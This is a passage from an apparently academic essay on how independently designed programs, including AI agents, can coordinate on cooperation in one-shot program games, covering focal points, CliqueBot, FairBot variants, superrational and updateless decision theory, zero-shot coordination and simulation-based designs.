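In *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, Myerson (2009) concludes that anything in a game's environment or history can lead players to an equilibrium if it focuses their attention on it. Following Schelling, he also argues that a theory of which equilibrium to choose becomes self-enforcing once everyone accepts it. A textbook's recommendation would work this way, and so would the shortest-program rule if it became famous enough. Whoever writes the textbook would then have some power over which program designers choose, which is a motive for publishing such a recommendation.

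Alberti, Sugden and Tsutsui (2012), in *Salience as an emergent property*, model how such conventions could grow without a recommendation. In their model, people who face a new problem choose the action that seems most similar to one that worked before, and conventions tend to form around the similarities that people perceive most reliably. This favours precedent over taste, because two designers can easily agree on whether a program is the one in the textbook but may well disagree about which of two programs is more elegant.

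For AI designers, training data could take the place of the textbook. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues note in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) that many AI agents rely on language models with similar training data and design features, and that some run on the same model. They call the resulting similarity in behaviour primary monoculture when it occurs without any incentive to match, and strategic monoculture when the models adjust how similar they are in response to incentives. Two copies of a model might write similar programs because they have the same habits, or they might deliberately choose a well-known program because each expects the other to know it. The models in the paper's experiments showed both kinds of similarity, but the tasks, such as naming a city or a letter, called for much shorter answers than a program.

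Training data also contains many versions of the same design, so being common makes a design easy to recall but does not give it a unique text. A model could learn the idea behind CliqueBot from a dozen sources and still name the variables differently each time it wrote the program.

Shared sources can also make a bad outcome conspicuous. Most textbooks present defection as the solution to the Prisoner's Dilemma, so DefectBot may be the first program many designers think of. Myerson shows how a community can get stuck with a bad outcome. On two islands, people meet in pairs each day and choose to be friendly or aggressive. Each gets 50 if both are friendly and 20 if both are aggressive. If only one is friendly, she gets 0 and the other gets 40. People on one island expect friendliness and people on the other expect aggression, and both expectations are self-fulfilling. A person on the aggressive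 island who is friendly lowers her own payoff from 20 to 0.

Designers could escape such an expectation more easily. In a community where everyone else submits DefectBot, a designer who submits CliqueBot or FairBot still gets 1, the same as she would get with DefectBot. She gets more as soon as she meets someone who has made the same choice.

### An idea, a specification or a file

Papers mostly make ideas well known, rather than exact code. A reader of the work on FairBot will remember something like "search for a proof that the other program cooperates, and cooperate if you find one", but probably not every symbol of the program. Whether remembering the idea is enough for cooperation depends on the kind of program.

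Knowing the idea behind CliqueBot isn't enough for two designers to coordinate, because they will still write different files. In Schelling's terms, knowing only the idea is like agreeing to meet at a house on a map that has thousands of them.

For FairBot the idea may be enough, since FairBot checks what the other program will do, not whether its text matches. But each program's search must be able to find its proof, and different proof systems or length limits can prevent that. The designers must also remember the idea correctly. If both recall it as "cooperate unless you find a proof that the other program defects", they will submit CupodBots, which defect against each other.

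Grounded FairBot needs even less agreement. If one designer sets ε at 0.1 and the other sets it at 0.05, and they write their code independently, their programs will still cooperate as long as each can run the other.

A prominent specification would settle more of the details. For FairBot, it could fix the programming language, the proof system, the way to represent programs as logical statements, and the length limit. Designers could then write different code that is much more likely to be compatible. The length limit would still need to be generous enough for the more complicated version.

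A specification of CliqueBot's behaviour does not help in the same way, because two programs can meet it and have different texts. To help, a specification would have to determine every character. The shortest-program rule does this when both designers use the same language and criteria, even if nobody has ever published the resulting file.

The designers could also use one prominent file and identify it by its hash, a short string that a standard function computes from the file's contents. Changing even one character almost certainly changes the hash, so two designers who have never spoken can each check that they have the file listed in a textbook or repository. The check would catch the stray spaces that worried Howard. Using the same file is enough for any program that cooperates with exact copies of itself.

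| What is prominent | What can still differ | CliqueBot | FairBot | Grounded FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An idea | Almost all the details | Not enough | Enough if each search finds its proof | Enough if each program can run the other |
| A specification | The wording of the code | Not enough unless it fixes every character | Enough if the length limit suits both versions | Enough |
| One file | Nothing | Enough | Enough if the length limit is long enough | Enough |

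More people are likely to know an idea than a particular file, so designers may have to choose between the option that more people know and the one that more reliably leads to cooperation among those who choose it. Suppose that 60 per cent of other designers write their own FairBots and 40 per cent submit one famous CliqueBot file. A designer who submits that file earns 1.8 on average, while one who writes a FairBot earns 1 + 1.2c, where c is the probability that two independently written FairBots cooperate. FairBot is the better choice if c is greater than two-thirds, but below that the file is better, even though more designers chose FairBot.

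### Conspicuous to whom?

What stands out to one group may not stand out to another. Schelling observes that people lost in a circular area might all go to its centre, but that only someone with mathematical training would expect to meet a partner at the centre of gravity of an irregular area. An economist might think first of Tennenholtz's program and a logician of FairBot. A programmer who has read neither literature might think of a program that simply copies the other's move, which runs forever against a copy of itself. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) warn in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* against assuming that models find the same things salient as people do, and report that models from the same family coordinate better with one another.

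This is a serious objection to the claim that one program is the most conspicuous to everybody. The shortest-program rule at least aims at an answer that is the same for every designer. But a designer only needs to share a focal point with the designers whose programs hers will meet, just as Gauthier's travellers needed to know only about trains from Leicester. If a company's programs deal only with those of other firms in its industry, a file known to every firm in the industry is conspicuous enough, even if it is obscure elsewhere.

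The reply works less well when communities mix. Suppose 30 per cent of designers belong to one community and 70 per cent to another, and each community has its own standard CliqueBot file. A designer from the smaller community who meets people at random expects 1.6 points if she submits her own community's file and 2.4 if she submits the other's. If nine out of ten of her encounters are with her own community, she expects 2.8 and 1.2 respectively. To choose well, she has to know that the other community exists, which file it uses, and how often she will meet its members. In an open market where anyone can submit a program, she may know none of these things.

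## The view that identical reasoning leads to the same program

A designer in an open market may know nothing about the other designer's community, training or reading, but she knows that they both face the same problem. If the problem has a right answer and both reason well, both should find it, just as two people who do the same sum correctly get the same total. The AI researcher Douglas Hofstadter based a theory of cooperation, which he called superrationality, on this idea.

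### Hofstadter's argument and his twenty friends

Hofstadter made this argument in magazine columns in 1983, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (1985). Suppose two players in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma are fully rational and have the same information. If reasoning alone determines what to do, it determines the same move for both, so either both cooperate or both defect. With the payoffs used here, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, so each should cooperate.

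Both players must be rational, and each must also rely on the other being rational, on the other relying on her rationality, and so on without end. Hofstadter therefore defines superrational players recursively, as players who take into account that they belong to a group of superrational players.

He also checks whether such players would do better by randomising. If both cooperate with the same probability p, each expects 3p² + 4p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² points, which simplifies to 1 + 2p. This is highest when p is 1, so superrational players always cooperate.

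Hofstadter tried the problem on twenty friends. He asked each for a single move, to be used against all nineteen other players. For each pair of players, *Scientific American* paid $3 each if both cooperated and $1 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got $5 and the cooperator nothing. Everyone would have received $57 if all had cooperated and $19 if all had defected. Fourteen friends defected and six cooperated, so each defector received $43 and each cooperator $15.

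Hofstadter had expected most of the players to cooperate, and he thought even the cooperators he heard from had the wrong reasons. One had flipped a coin, and another didn't want to go on record in an international journal as a defector. Scott Buresh came closer to Hofstadter's reasoning. He assumed he was typical, and since he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, he correctly predicted six or seven cooperators. But he calculated that he would earn more by defecting against such a group, so he defected. He didn't consider that the others could make the same calculation.

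The experiment was small and informal, and Hofstadter later wished his letter had stressed that all the players were rational. Almost nobody who took part reasoned superrationally, so the experiment can't show what superrational players would do. But it gives a designer little reason to assume that an intelligent stranger will reason that way.

### The causal objection

One of the defectors, Sidney Nagel, explained that his choice wouldn't affect anyone else's, so he might as well treat the other choices as fixed. Causal decision theory approaches the problem the same way. It recommends the act with the best expected effects, and if the other player's move is fixed, defecting always earns one more point than cooperating.

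Hofstadter replies by imagining the other players' answers in sealed envelopes. A player who thinks "I can't change these, so I'll defect" assumes her reasoning is unconnected to the reasoning that produced those answers. He compares her to someone who divides 507 by 13, writes down 49, checks her work and corrects it to 39. When she finds her mistake, she changes her beliefs about what the other envelopes contain, even though their contents stay the same.

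The comparison shows that a player's conclusion can be evidence about what others have concluded. A causal decision theorist can accept this and still defect. If reason recommends defection, all rational players will defect, and each can predict that the others will. Hofstadter therefore needs a further premise, that a player should choose by comparing a world in which everyone cooperates with one in which everyone defects. Causal decision theorists reject that premise.

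The same dispute arises over Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if it expected the player to take only that box, and nothing if it expected her to also take a second box, which contains $1,000. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, since the contents are already settled, but people who take only the closed box tend to end up far richer. Greene (2018) argues in *Success-First Decision Theories* that this does not vindicate evidential decision theory, which recommends taking only the closed box, because that theory's success does not generalise to other problems.

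The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz raises another difficulty in a discussion of functional decision theory, a later theory similar in spirit to superrationality. To evaluate an option, an agent must suppose that the theory recommends it, even if the theory necessarily recommends something else. Hofstadter's player similarly has to compare what would follow from "reason recommends cooperating" and from "reason recommends defecting", though at most one of these can be true. Philosophers have no agreed account of how to reason from an impossible supposition.

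### Why superrational designers would need conditional programs

Suppose now that the players choose programs, and that each designer is certain the other reasons exactly as she does. By Hofstadter's argument, both should submit CooperateBot, and each gets 3. They don't need to write the same file, because any two versions of CooperateBot cooperate. Superrational designers with this certainty would therefore not need conditional cooperators and would have no selection problem.

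Conditional programs become useful when a designer is unsure whether the other designer reasons as she does. Let s be the probability that they reason alike and so make the same choice, and suppose that otherwise the other designer submits DefectBot. CooperateBot then earns 3s on average. If there is only one version of CliqueBot to choose, it earns 3s + (1 − s), or 1 + 2s. CliqueBot does better whenever s is less than 1, because it gets 1 instead of 0 against DefectBot.

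If s is 0.3, the share of Hofstadter's friends who cooperated, CooperateBot earns 0.9 and CliqueBot earns 1.6. Two designers who both reasoned their way to DefectBot would earn 1 each, so at this value of s CooperateBot is worse than giving up on cooperation.

Doubt can also reinforce itself. Hofstadter describes a game, invented by his friend Bob Wolf, in which twenty people each sit alone in front of a button. Anyone who pushes it gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. A player who thinks that each of the others has more than about an 11 per cent chance of pushing, independently of the rest, should push. A player may start with a much smaller doubt, but if she notices that she is wavering, she has reason to think that the others are wavering too, which increases her doubt. Hofstadter calls this "reverberant doubt".

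CliqueBot prevents this in the program game. It gets at least 1 against any program, so a designer's doubts lower her expected payoff but don't give her a reason to choose DefectBot.

The causal objection is also weaker when players choose conditional programs. A causal decision theorist choosing a move would defect whatever she expected the other player to do, but if she is choosing a program and expects the other player to submit a particular CliqueBot, she will submit the same one. She and a superrational designer can therefore both choose that CliqueBot, though for different reasons. They still need a reason to expect that version rather than another.

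### When several programs are equally good

Suppose there are n versions of CliqueBot and the designers have no shared way to tell the versions apart. Each designer can do no better than pick at random, so each expects 1 + 2/n points, as with programs tied for shortest. With ten versions, that is 1.2 points, only a little better than mutual defection.

The two designers have reasoned identically, and both have correctly concluded that they should randomise. But identical reasoning only guarantees that they follow the same procedure, and randomising usually gives them different programs.

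This means that CliqueBot's protection can greatly reduce a designer's expected payoff. With ten versions and a probability s that the other designer reasons alike, CliqueBot earns only 1 + 0.2s, while CooperateBot still earns 3s. A superrational designer would do better with CooperateBot whenever s is above about 0.36, though she would risk a payoff of 0 to avoid having to match the other designer's file.

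In Hofstadter's Platonia Dilemma, identical reasoners have to randomise because they need to act differently. Twenty people can each send in their name for a prize of a billion dollars, which is paid only if exactly one name arrives. If they all reason to the same definite answer, nobody wins. Hofstadter's solution is for each person to send their name with probability 1/20, which produces a winner about 38 per cent of the time. Designers choosing a CliqueBot need to act alike instead, but they also end up relying on chance.

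*Identifiability Problem for Superrational Decision Theories*, an online essay, shows that whether two exact copies of a designer would pick the same version without needing chance depends on how the options are labelled. In its example, the copies each choose heads or tails. If they win by matching, both can pick heads because it comes first in the alphabet. Swapping one player's labels turns this into a game they win by choosing differently. Any fixed rule then makes them lose, and so does a coin flip if their random number generators are identical too.

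The same reasoning can also lead two designers to submit different files. Suppose there are two versions of CliqueBot, and one designer's computer lists them in the opposite order from the other's. If both designers reason "I'll take the first, and so will she", they will submit different files and get 1 each. Picking at random would have given them an average of 2.

Real programs are easier to match because both designers can read the text of each file. They could sort the ten files alphabetically and take the first or the last, or they could take the shortest or the earliest published. Any of these rules would work if both designers followed it, but they now have to choose between rules instead of files. If three rules seem equally good and each selects a different file, picking a rule at random gives the designers a one in three chance of matching and an expected payoff of about 1.67.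 That is better than 1.2, but to reach 3 they need one rule to stand out, so the choice again depends on salience.

### Updateless decision theory and the choice of a whole rule

The cryptographer Wei Dai met a related problem while working on updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent considers what would logically follow if its program returned a particular output. The problem led him to revise the theory in *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)*. He restated the problem in a 2011 message, which he reposted in *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"*. An agent learns that it has a copy and that one of them is number 1 and the other number 2. Each must choose option A or B without communicating. They get $10 each if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same.

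McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out the original and revised versions formally. In UDT1, an agent that has received input X chooses the output Y that maximises

Σ M(X, Y, E) · U(E),

where the sum runs over the possible histories E, U(E) is the value of a history, and M(X, Y, E) is the probability of that history if the agent returns Y on receiving X. Copy 1 therefore compares A with B for an agent that has been told "1", and does not explicitly plan what copy 2 should do. It can easily find the two options equally good.

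In UDT1.1, the agent chooses a rule f, which assigns an output to every possible input, before it considers which input it has received. It chooses the f that maximises Σ M(f, E) · U(E). There are four possible rules here.

| Rule | Copy 1 chooses | Copy 2 chooses | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | A | A | $0 |
| A if 1, B if 2 | A | B | $10 |
| B if 1, A if 2 | B | A | $10 |
| Always B | B | B | $0 |

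UDT1.1 lets the copies coordinate on different actions by choosing a whole rule, but two rules tie for best, and UDT1.1 does not select between them. True copies break the tie in the same way because they run the same code, but agents written by different designers might not. If agent 1 follows the second rule in the table and agent 2 follows the third, both choose A and get nothing.

Dai's later proposal, UDT2, is closer to the program game, because each agent chooses which program to turn itself into. He considers a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one agent has far more computing time than the other. The faster agent might simulate the slower one, learn its move and then defect. Dai suggests that the slower agent should become a program K, which simulates both original agents and cooperates only if both turn themselves into K within a time limit. Once the faster agent works this out, its best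 choice is to become K too.

K resembles CliqueBot and has the same weakness, because a K with a different time limit would be a different program. The faster agent can deal with this by finding out which version the slower one chose, but two designers can't do that if they choose without seeing each other's work. When Dai reposted the idea, he wrote that he was not very happy with it.

### Training agents to cooperate with strangers

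Machine learning researchers study a similar problem called zero-shot coordination, in which separately trained agents must work together the first time they meet. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, ask which learning rule independent designers should use if their agents will meet in situations they can't discuss beforehand.

Their simplest example has ten levers. Two players each pull one, and both get 1 point if they choose the same lever. If nothing distinguishes the levers, each player's expected score is 0.1. Now suppose matching on one of the levers gives only 0.9 points. It is the only lever both players can identify, so they can both choose it and get 0.9, whereas picking at random from the nine better levers gives an expected score of about 0.11.

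The usual training method, self-play, has an agent practise with itself. Self-play agents learned to match on one of the better levers, but failed when paired with agents from other training runs that had settled on different levers. Other-play avoids this by training each agent with a partner whose labels change at random, in any way that leaves the game the same. A strategy that depends on a particular label then does badly, so the agents learn to choose the 0.9 lever. In the card game Hanabi, agents trained this way also scored higher with independently trained partners than self-play agents did.

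The same reasoning could lead program designers to choose an inferior CliqueBot. Suppose that nine indistinguishable versions always cooperate with their own copies, while a tenth does so with probability 0.9, with each copy randomising independently. Two copies of the tenth earn an average of 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 2.8 points each. Designers who pick at random from the other nine expect only 1.22 points each, so they do better with the flawed program, which they can both single out because it is unique.

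Hu and colleagues claimed that designers with no shared labels do best if they all use other-play. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) show in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that this can fail when several strategies tie for best. In their example, two players choose between two levers twice, gaining 1 point each time they match and losing 1 each time they don't. After the first round, each sees which lever the other chose.

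Whether the players match in the first round is luck. If they do, they can match again by both repeating their choice or by both switching. Each convention is worth 0.5 points on average over the whole game, and other-play ranks them equally. If one player repeats and the other switches, they lose 0.5 points on average instead.

Treutlein and colleagues solve the formal problem by adding a tie-breaker. Each designer trains several agents, scores them with the same randomly generated function and keeps the one with the highest score. They prove this is the best possible solution when designers share an algorithm but not labels. In two small games, agents chosen this way came close to the best possible score when paired with agents from other training runs.

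But they don't think it satisfactorily answers the original question. Designers who can agree on an arbitrary scoring function have already made the kind of arrangement the problem was meant to rule out, and could equally have agreed on a version number for CliqueBot. A natural bias that all designers share, such as a preference for simplicity, would be less arbitrary and could favour repeating a successful choice over switching.

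The paper ends by proposing a different version of the problem, in which designers may share high-level ideas but not code, parameters or random seeds. This is close to the position of two designers who have read about CliqueBot and must each write their own. Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge that the line between a high-level idea and an implementation detail is vague, and leave it to future work.

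### Asking which rule would be best for both

Team reasoning, which Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed, requires less of the players. A player looks for the rule that would give the best result if everyone followed it, and then does her part. She doesn't have to believe that the other player's mind works exactly like hers, or that her own choice is evidence about the other's.

Suppose that only two CliqueBots are available, one that always cooperates with its copies and a flawed one that does so with probability 0.9. Each designer wants to submit whatever the other submits, so her best choice depends on the other's, which depends in turn on hers. Both submitting the reliable version is an equilibrium, but so is both submitting the flawed one. Team reasoning selects the reliable version, because a rule of submitting it would earn 3 each and a rule of submitting the flawed one would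 earn 2.8. If there are nine indistinguishable reliable versions, a rule of submitting a reliable one would earn only 1.22 each on average, so the best rule is to submit the flawed one.

A designer can follow this reasoning without being sure that the other designer will. Suppose the other designer submits the flawed but unique program with probability r, and otherwise picks one of the nine reliable versions at random. Submitting the flawed program earns 1 + 1.8r, and picking one of the nine earns 1 + 2(1 − r)/9. The flawed program is better if r is above about 11 per cent.

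In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, team reasoning recommends cooperating, even though a player who expects the other to cooperate would gain a point by defecting. In the program game, once a designer expects the other to submit a particular CliqueBot, submitting the same one is also best for her individually. A causal decision theorist can therefore accept the recommendation if she has reason to think that the other designer will reason as a team member.

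Team reasoning still doesn't choose between ten equally good versions of CliqueBot. "Submit version 1" and "submit version 7" would both earn 3 if everyone followed them, and without shared labels the designers have no common way to state these rules. They would do better with a rule that lets them submit different files, such as "submit any program that cooperates when it can prove that the other program will", as long as the resulting programs can find their proofs.

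## The view that designers need not pick the same program

A rule such as "submit a program that cooperates if it can prove that the other will" leaves each designer free to write her own code. If all sensible designs cooperate with one another, two designers don't need to choose the same code, or even the same kind of program. They also don't need to find the shortest program or know which one is famous.

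In an interview with Filan (2026), *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld favours programs that respond to what the other program does, regardless of its exact text, because independent designers are unlikely to write identical code.

Researchers call such designs robust, but Oesterheld admits that nobody has formalized robustness as a solution concept. Nash equilibrium doesn't capture it, because two CliqueBots are in equilibrium just as two FairBots are. A more practical check is to work out whether designs that use different methods cooperate with each other.

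### Four designs that cooperate with one another

In his 2022 note, Oesterheld did this for FairBot, Grounded FairBot, PrudentBot and Critch and colleagues' CIMCIC ("cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation"). He also gave PrudentBot an adjustable threshold, θ.

```
CIMCIC(opp):
    if there is a proof that
       "if CIMCIC(opp) = C, then opp(CIMCIC) = C": return C
    else: return D

PrudentBot(opp):
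    if there is a proof that opp(PrudentBot) = C
       and a proof that opp(DefectBot) = D
           with probability at least θ: return C
    else: return D
```

CIMCIC needs to prove only that the other program will cooperate if CIMCIC does, which is a weaker claim than the one FairBot must prove, that the other program will cooperate. CIMCIC still can't be exploited, as long as the proof system proves only true statements. Whenever CIMCIC cooperates, it has proved the conditional, and its own cooperation meets the condition, so the other program must cooperate too.

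Two CIMCICs cooperate with each other rather than getting stuck, each waiting for the other. If their texts are identical, both halves of the conditional are the same statement, so the proof is trivial. If the texts differ, a proof that both programs cooperate would yield a proof of each program's conditional, and both would then cooperate. The system can verify this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that both cooperate.

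Oesterheld's theorem shows that if ε is above 0 and at most 2/3, and θ is at most 1 − ε, each of the four designs cooperates with its own copy and with the other three, and every such pair is a program equilibrium. Earlier papers had covered six of the ten pairs, counting each design with itself. Oesterheld added the pair of PrudentBot and CIMCIC and the three pairs that combine Grounded FairBot with a proof-based design.

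These pairs are equilibria because no program can earn more than 3 against any of the four. This holds for the three proof-based designs because they are not exploitable. Grounded FairBot is exploitable, but the limit on ε keeps DefectBot's average of 1 + 3ε from exceeding 3. A program that cooperates with Grounded FairBot only some of the time earns an average between 1 + 3ε and the 3 it would get by always cooperating.

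CliqueBot is not compatible with any of the four because their texts differ from its own. Suppose the other designer is equally likely to submit each of five programs, namely the four designs and one particular CliqueBot. Submitting FairBot then yields an expected 2.6 points, while submitting the same CliqueBot yields about 1.4.

### The proof for FairBot and Grounded FairBot

FairBot searches for a proof, while Grounded FairBot runs the other program, so it isn't obvious that they will cooperate. Let F be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with Grounded FairBot" and G the sentence "Grounded FairBot cooperates with FairBot". As before, □G means that G has a proof.

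1. FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that Grounded FairBot cooperates with it. This follows from FairBot's code, so ⊢ □G → F.
2. Grounded FairBot either cooperates outright or copies FairBot's move. If FairBot cooperates, Grounded FairBot therefore cooperates in both cases, so ⊢ F → G.
3. Chaining these two lines gives ⊢ □G → G.
4. By Löb's theorem, ⊢ G.
5. FairBot's search therefore finds a proof of G, and FairBot cooperates.
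6. Grounded FairBot either cooperates outright or copies that cooperation, so it cooperates too.

This is simpler than the proof for two FairBots, where each program's cooperation depended on a proof about the other, because only FairBot needs a proof here. Oesterheld's explanation is that playing against Grounded FairBot is like playing against a copy of oneself, because it nearly always makes the same move as its opponent.

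Line 2 involves a random event, which Peano Arithmetic doesn't describe directly. Oesterheld treats the randomness as a string of bits that the program receives as input. If ε is 1/4, for example, Grounded FairBot cooperates outright when the first two bits are both 0, and otherwise runs the other program. The proof then has only these two cases to cover.

CIMCIC's cooperation with Grounded FairBot doesn't depend on Löb's theorem. CIMCIC searches for a proof that its own cooperation implies Grounded FairBot's, and the argument in line 2 provides one.

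All these proofs assume that the programs use the same proof system and that proofs can be of any length. Allowing for limits on length can be difficult. In a note added in 2021 to their paper on FairBot and PrudentBot, Barasz and colleagues said that nobody had yet proved bounded versions of its results.

### Settings that have to fit together

PrudentBot is the only one of the four designs whose compatibility depends on a numerical setting. The setting is part of its second test, which checks whether the other program defects against DefectBot.

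PrudentBot runs this test in a slightly stronger proof system, Peano Arithmetic plus the assumption that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. If Peano Arithmetic were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, so FairBot would find a "proof" that DefectBot cooperates and would cooperate with it. Proving that FairBot defects against DefectBot therefore requires the assumption that Peano Arithmetic is consistent.

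Grounded FairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε, so it defects with probability 1 − ε and fails any test that requires certain defection. Oesterheld's version of PrudentBot therefore uses a threshold θ, and accepts any program that provably defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. Grounded FairBot passes if θ is at most 1 − ε.

Suppose one designer submits Grounded FairBot with ε at 0.05 and the other submits PrudentBot with θ at 0.99. Grounded FairBot defects against DefectBot only 95 per cent of the time, short of the 99 per cent that PrudentBot requires, so PrudentBot defects. Grounded FairBot cooperates outright 5 per cent of the time and otherwise copies the defection. On average, its designer gets 0.95 points and PrudentBot's designer gets 1.15. If θ were 0.95 or lower, both would get 3.

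The designers could avoid this failure without consulting each other if PrudentBot's designer chose a low threshold. With θ at 1/3, PrudentBot accepts every Grounded FairBot whose ε is at most 2/3. It still defects against CooperateBot, because CooperateBot never defects against DefectBot. The designer of Grounded FairBot could instead choose a smaller ε, but this makes the program slower. If ε is small enough to satisfy a threshold of 0.99, two Grounded FairBots that meet make a chain of about a hundred calls on average. Oesterheld suggests in the interview with Filan that a clever compiler could recognise what such a chain will do and skip most of it.

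Other robust designs can also have incompatible settings. Critch and colleagues describe a FairBot that cooperates with probability q if it can prove that the other program cooperates with probability at least q. When two copies with q at 0.95 meet, both cooperate at least 90 per cent of the time. But if one designer sets q at 0.90 and the other at 0.95, the first program never cooperates often enough to meet the second's threshold. The second therefore defects, and so the first does too.

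Testing the other program's behaviour is also not enough to make a program safe or cooperative. Oesterheld and Filan discuss a program that cooperates if it can prove "if I defect, the other will defect". It cooperates with its own copy, but it can prove the same statement about DefectBot, so it cooperates with DefectBot and gets 0. Critch and colleagues describe CIMCIC's mirror image, a program that defects if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the other's defection. Two such programs defect against each other, and each also defects against CupodBot.

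Oesterheld considers his theorem reassuring because the four designs take fairly different approaches. But all four come from a small group of researchers who were trying to solve the same problem and built on one another's work. A designer who hasn't read this literature could still write a program that is incompatible with them. The theorem greatly reduces what two designers need to have in common, but both must still choose from a family of compatible designs.

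### Designs that run each other

A program can often run another program that it can't prove anything about. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a large neural network, which may be impossible to analyse by proof. They study simulation-based programs, which use the other program's code only by running it, so they treat two opponents alike if those opponents behave alike.

A chain of simulations resembles a repeated game. The call that cooperates outright plays the first round, and each call above it responds to the round before. Oesterheld compares Grounded FairBot to tit-for-tat, which also starts by cooperating. A designer can likewise turn other repeated-game strategies into programs for a one-shot game if they look back only one round.

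With three players, the method fails if each program tries to simulate both of the others. When ε is 0.1, each call starts 1.8 further calls on average, so the number of simulations tends to grow. Cooper and colleagues' analysis implies that the chance of ever finishing is at most one in nine.

Their solution is for each program to decide how deep its simulations will go before it starts them. The program reads a sequence of random numbers until one falls below ε, and the number of entries before that one is its time step. At step 0 it acts without simulating anyone. At step 3 it runs all the programs at steps 0, 1 and 2 by giving them its random sequence with some early entries removed. It then responds to the whole history. Every simulation is at an earlier step than the program that started it, so the process ends. If the programs also store their results instead of repeating simulations,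 the average running time is finite.

This solution requires more of the designers than Grounded FairBot does. Each program must take its random numbers from an input that the others can alter, and the programs must all use these numbers in a similar way.

The payoffs these programs can sustain depend on whether they share a random sequence. If they do, and use the same ε, they are all at the same time step and respond to the same history. Cooper and colleagues prove that the programs can then sustain any combination of average payoffs that the players could reach, including by coordinating their random choices, as long as each player gets more than her guaranteed minimum.

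Without shared randomness, some of these outcomes cannot be achieved. In one of the paper's examples, three pirates divide 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. If one defects, she gets 14 and the others get nothing. If the other two both hire lawyers, they stop her and everyone gets 9, but a single lawyer has no effect on a defector.

If the pirates' programs share randomness, the two cooperators see the same history and can hire lawyers together. Otherwise, each must rely on separate simulations. A pirate can then write a program that defects three-quarters of the time, so that each of the others detects the defection at most three-quarters of the time. Since they detect it independently, both hire lawyers in at most nine-sixteenths of cases. The defector then averages at least 10.75 gold pieces, more than the 10 she would get by cooperating. If the others punish her by defecting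 instead, she still averages about 10.66. Cooper and colleagues prove that no simulation-based programs can sustain full cooperation in this game without shared randomness, provided that the programs can't punish a defector by not halting.

The Prisoner's Dilemma used here doesn't have this problem, because each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's move. Cooper and colleagues show that in such games, simulation-based programs can sustain, without shared randomness, any outcome that the players could reach by moving independently, as long as each gets more than her guaranteed minimum.

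Simulation can also support cooperation between programs that have almost nothing in common. In another of the paper's games, player 1 has $3, which she can keep or send to player 2. If she sends it, the money doubles to $6, and player 2 either keeps everything or returns $4. Player 2 submits a program that always returns the $4. Player 1's program runs player 2's program twice, with independent random numbers, and sends the money only if both runs return the $4.

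Checking player 2's program with one run would not be enough. If the program kept everything with probability q, player 2 would get an average of (1 − q)(2 + 4q) dollars with one check. This is $2.25 when q is 1/4, compared with $2 for always returning the money. With two checks the average is (1 − q)²(2 + 4q) dollars, which is never more than $2, so player 2 gains nothing by sometimes keeping everything.

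### When there is more than one good outcome

Simulation can sustain a range of outcomes, so two designers could both write robust programs and still aim for different ones. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the range includes (3, 3) but also lopsided outcomes such as (1.5, 3.5). The difference in aims is unlikely to matter much in this game, because (3, 3) is the obvious choice. Oesterheld's compatibility theorem covers only the Prisoner's Dilemma, and all four of its designs aim for mutual cooperation.

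Other games have several efficient outcomes, meaning outcomes where no player could do better without another doing worse. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two AI assistants scheduling a meeting for their principals. Slot 1 gives player 1 a payoff of 3 and player 2 a payoff of 1, slot 2 reverses these payoffs, and slot 3 gives both players a payoff of 1. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both players get 0.

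A FairBot for this game would need a rule for which slot counts as cooperation. Suppose the two players' programs aim for different slots. Player 1's program chooses slot 1 if it can prove that player 2's program will choose slot 1, and player 2's program applies the same test to slot 2. If each program otherwise chooses slot 3, neither finds its proof, so both choose slot 3 and each player gets 1 point. But if each falls back on its own player's favourite slot, they choose different slots and both players get 0.

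DiGiovanni and colleagues propose programs that renegotiate. These programs compute the outcome of their default choices and, if it is inefficient, look for an improvement that both will accept. The paper proves that each player can secure at least the lowest payoff she would get in any efficient outcome, without the players first agreeing on which efficient outcome to aim for. The result assumes, among other things, that each player is certain the other won't punish her for being willing to renegotiate.

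In the scheduling game, this guarantees each player 1 point instead of a possible 0. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it guarantees nothing, because one player cooperating while the other defects is also an efficient outcome, and it gives the cooperator 0.

Renegotiation also requires a common design. Each program has to recognise that the other follows the renegotiation template, and both need the same rule for choosing among the improvements they would accept. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that the players have no conflict of interest over this rule, since each can adjust what she is willing to accept. But the players still have to choose the same rule, which the paper compares to choosing a common programming language for CliqueBot.

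## Whether a shortest cooperating program exists independently of language

The shortest-program rule also depends on the programming language, because the same program can be long in one language and short in another. Howard's CliqueBot takes nearly forty lines of BASIC. Tennenholtz's takes five, because his language has a variable, `MyProgram`, that holds the program's own text.

The choice of language wouldn't matter if one cooperating program were shortest in every language that designers might use. Some authors treat description length as independent of language. In the standard textbook on the subject, Ming Li and Paul Vitányi claim that it gives an "objective and absolute definition of 'simplicity'" (quoted in Sterkenburg 2016, *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*). Such claims usually rest on the invariance theorem.

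### The invariance theorem

A language is universal if it can run programs from every other language, given a translator. Let U and V be two universal languages, and let K_U(s) be the length of the shortest U program that produces s. A translator from V to U is a piece of U code, t, such that t followed by any V program x does in U what x does in V. If the shortest translator has length c, then for every s,

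K_U(s) ≤ K_V(s) + c.

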